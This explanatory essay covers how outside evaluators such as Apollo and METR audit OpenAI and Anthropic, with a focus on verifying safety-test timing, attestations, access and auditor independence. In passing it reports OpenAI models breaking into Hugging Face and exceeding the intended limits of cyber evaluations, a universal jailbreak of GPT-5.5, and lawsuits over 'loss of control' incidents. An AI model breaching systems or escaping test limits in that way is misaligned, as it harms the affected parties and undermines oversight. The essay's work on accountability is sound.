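Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that staff had used a model for three weeks before its first safety test, Apollo would need to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI if an employee is mistaken, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of a report when no document supports it.

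### The access OpenAI promised in September

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive.

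Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Both thezvi and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, still consider the assessments reasonable projects if they lead to broader access.

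OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro reports that OpenAI also connects the pilot to its commitments under the White House Accord.

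Access to checkpoints, source code and training data is deeper than evaluators usually get in a week before launch, but it is still less than an employee has. The missing parts matter a great deal for verifying timing. For example, a Slack message might show who read a test result on 24 May, which a checkpoint can't.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has given one evaluator, METR, broader access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares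 the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, although those inspectors have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. The information Anthropic can redact includes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The date of a safety test would not normally fall into any of these categories, so METR could probably publish it.

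Other evaluators get less access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic is creating three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

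METR's separate report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, based on a review from 12 August to 29 October, shows some of what inside access can reveal about dates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the report, with training completed in July, August to September, and September to October. Outsiders probably wouldn't have learned this otherwise. If the report had given the dates of both each model's safety tests and its widespread internal use, readers could have checked which came first.

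Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would help others go faster. That is a plausible reason to redact research methods, but it would rarely justify redacting the date a test ended.

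### What a company attestation is worth

Even evaluators with good access depend on the company for some facts. For METR's GPT-5 evaluation, for example, OpenAI answered a checklist to confirm facts that METR couldn't establish by testing the model from outside. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier risk assessment.

Such answers are useful because they replace a vague assurance with a specific claim that can later be proved false, but the claim still hasn't been independently checked. If OpenAI's answers about GPT-5 were wrong, METR's conclusions could have been wrong too, and METR had no obvious way to find out.

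UK AISI had the same difficulty with GPT-5.5. After six hours of expert work, it found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting round the model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

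How much an attestation is worth depends mainly on how likely a company would be to sign a false one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 70% chance that a company finished its tests before approving a launch. Suppose also that 90% of companies that finished in time would sign a statement to that effect, and that half of those that didn't would sign it anyway. The probability after a signature is then

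(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 81%

If the threat of a later inspection cut false signatures from 50% to 5%, a signature would raise the probability to about 98%. A refusal would lower it to 32% without the threat and 20% with it. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, even though Apollo can't publish the underlying claim.

The statement "We tested the model extensively before release" commits a company to almost nothing. In a good attestation, the company would identify the model version by its hash, list the tests with their start and end times, and cite the records behind the statement. A named executive would sign it and promise to correct any error publicly. An auditor who later got access to the logs could check it in an afternoon.

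### Levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell whether an audit checked such statements or simply relied on them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels. The levels range from audits of a system over a limited period (level 1) to continuous verification designed to withstand deception (level 4).

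A level 1 audit of test timing might resemble the hypothetical case above. The auditor would spend a few weeks on one release and could find mistakes and careless claims, but would have to assume that the logs the company provided were genuine and complete. At level 4, the auditor would have to allow for forged records. It might receive copies of serving and evaluation logs in real time, so that nobody could invent a test afterwards. It would also need to look for computers whose activity those logs didn't record.

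Companies that claim an auditor confirmed their test dates could also state the audit's level. Otherwise, "independently audited" could mean anything from an interview with the testing team to a year of continuous monitoring.

No published review appears to have checked a frontier developer's test dates against its launch decision. The list of publications on METR's website up to 5 November 2026 includes model evaluations, attacks on companies' monitoring systems and reviews of their risk reports, but nothing described as an audit of timing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was informal, took place under non-disclosure agreements and should not count as an audit.

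METR's reviews show that outsiders can see confidential evidence and still publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Earlier, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted text and assessing whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. An auditor of timing could similarly read an unredacted release approval and confirm its date and signatories, while the company kept the rest secret from the public.

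METR has also assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, the assessment included a private report for each company as well as a public one. Companies may share more if a report is private, but a private report can't be used to settle a public dispute about dates.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who can end the work

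METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. But it still needs companies to give it access.

Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, and thinks Goodfire's part in the pilot looks like contract work. These ties may not matter much while Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but they would matter if Goodfire had to judge whether OpenAI had launched a model too early.

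Companies also choose who examines them. No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to host these evaluators, so either company could presumably decline to renew an arrangement after an embarrassing report. A regulator could reduce the resulting pressure on evaluators by assigning auditors for fixed terms, or by requiring a company to explain publicly why it ended an auditor's access.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed this. Anthropic said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts and only redacted confidential information. However, Reuters had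 seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face breach and removed non-public information, although the researchers said the main findings were unchanged. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation.

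Anthropic has also tried a reviewer with plenty of access but no independence. A Claude model spent 24 minutes reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, and Anthropic published the criticisms (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). One was that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a company's own product can't replace an outside auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but didn't, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

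### Employees as witnesses

Employees can tell auditors things they wouldn't know to ask about, just as insiders told the public that GPT-4o's tests lasted a single week. Someone who worked on a test may know that a manager read the results only after the launch, or that the team skipped a planned rerun and left no record of it.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

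Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to finish dangerous-capability tests before deployment, and a tester knows that one finished a week after. The tester could report this to the Attorney General as a breach, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework. If the company had made no promise about timing, the tester would probably need reasonable grounds to believe that the late test had created a serious danger.

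SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. It covers only employees responsible for safety risks, which may exclude an engineer who maintains the serving logs. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking to the government, but a short or late test may not break any law.

The firings at OpenAI, fair or not, could also make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator about a testing date that might embarrass the company. According to thezvi, the company's stated reason for the firings was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration.

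An employee's account is strongest when the person took part in the event, recorded it at the time and can point to a document that an auditor could find. Several employees repeating the same rumour count as one source. A court can sometimes obtain the documents without the company's agreement. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's Attorney General called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case reaches the point where each side must hand over relevant records, it could reveal more about OpenAI's testing dates than any of the four assessments.

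### Secrecy, security and staff time

Companies worry that evaluators will pass secrets to their rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that people who review several companies can pass on know-how without meaning to, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include stopping embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company employees watch them work. Using separate teams for each company would be a reasonable precaution. Having employees watch would be much worse if they sat in on interviews, because few interviewees would contradict the official account of the launch in front of a colleague who might report it.

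The security worry has some basis. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had exceeded the intended limits of cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. But OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face from inside the company, so keeping tests in-house doesn't remove this danger.

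Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, logs of every file opened, and rooms where auditors read documents without taking copies. An audit of timing would need less access than most evaluations. The auditor could do nearly all of it with version hashes, start and end times, names and approval documents, without needing access to the weights or knowledge of how the company trained the model. Messages are more sensitive, but a search limited to one model and the weeks around its launch would exclude most of a company's secrets.

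Audits also take staff time, because employees have to find records, set up secure access and answer questions. Besides standard terms, Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work. A company could save more time by recording the seven dates as it prepares each release. Finding them a year later, after people have left and systems have deleted old logs, would take much longer and might fail.
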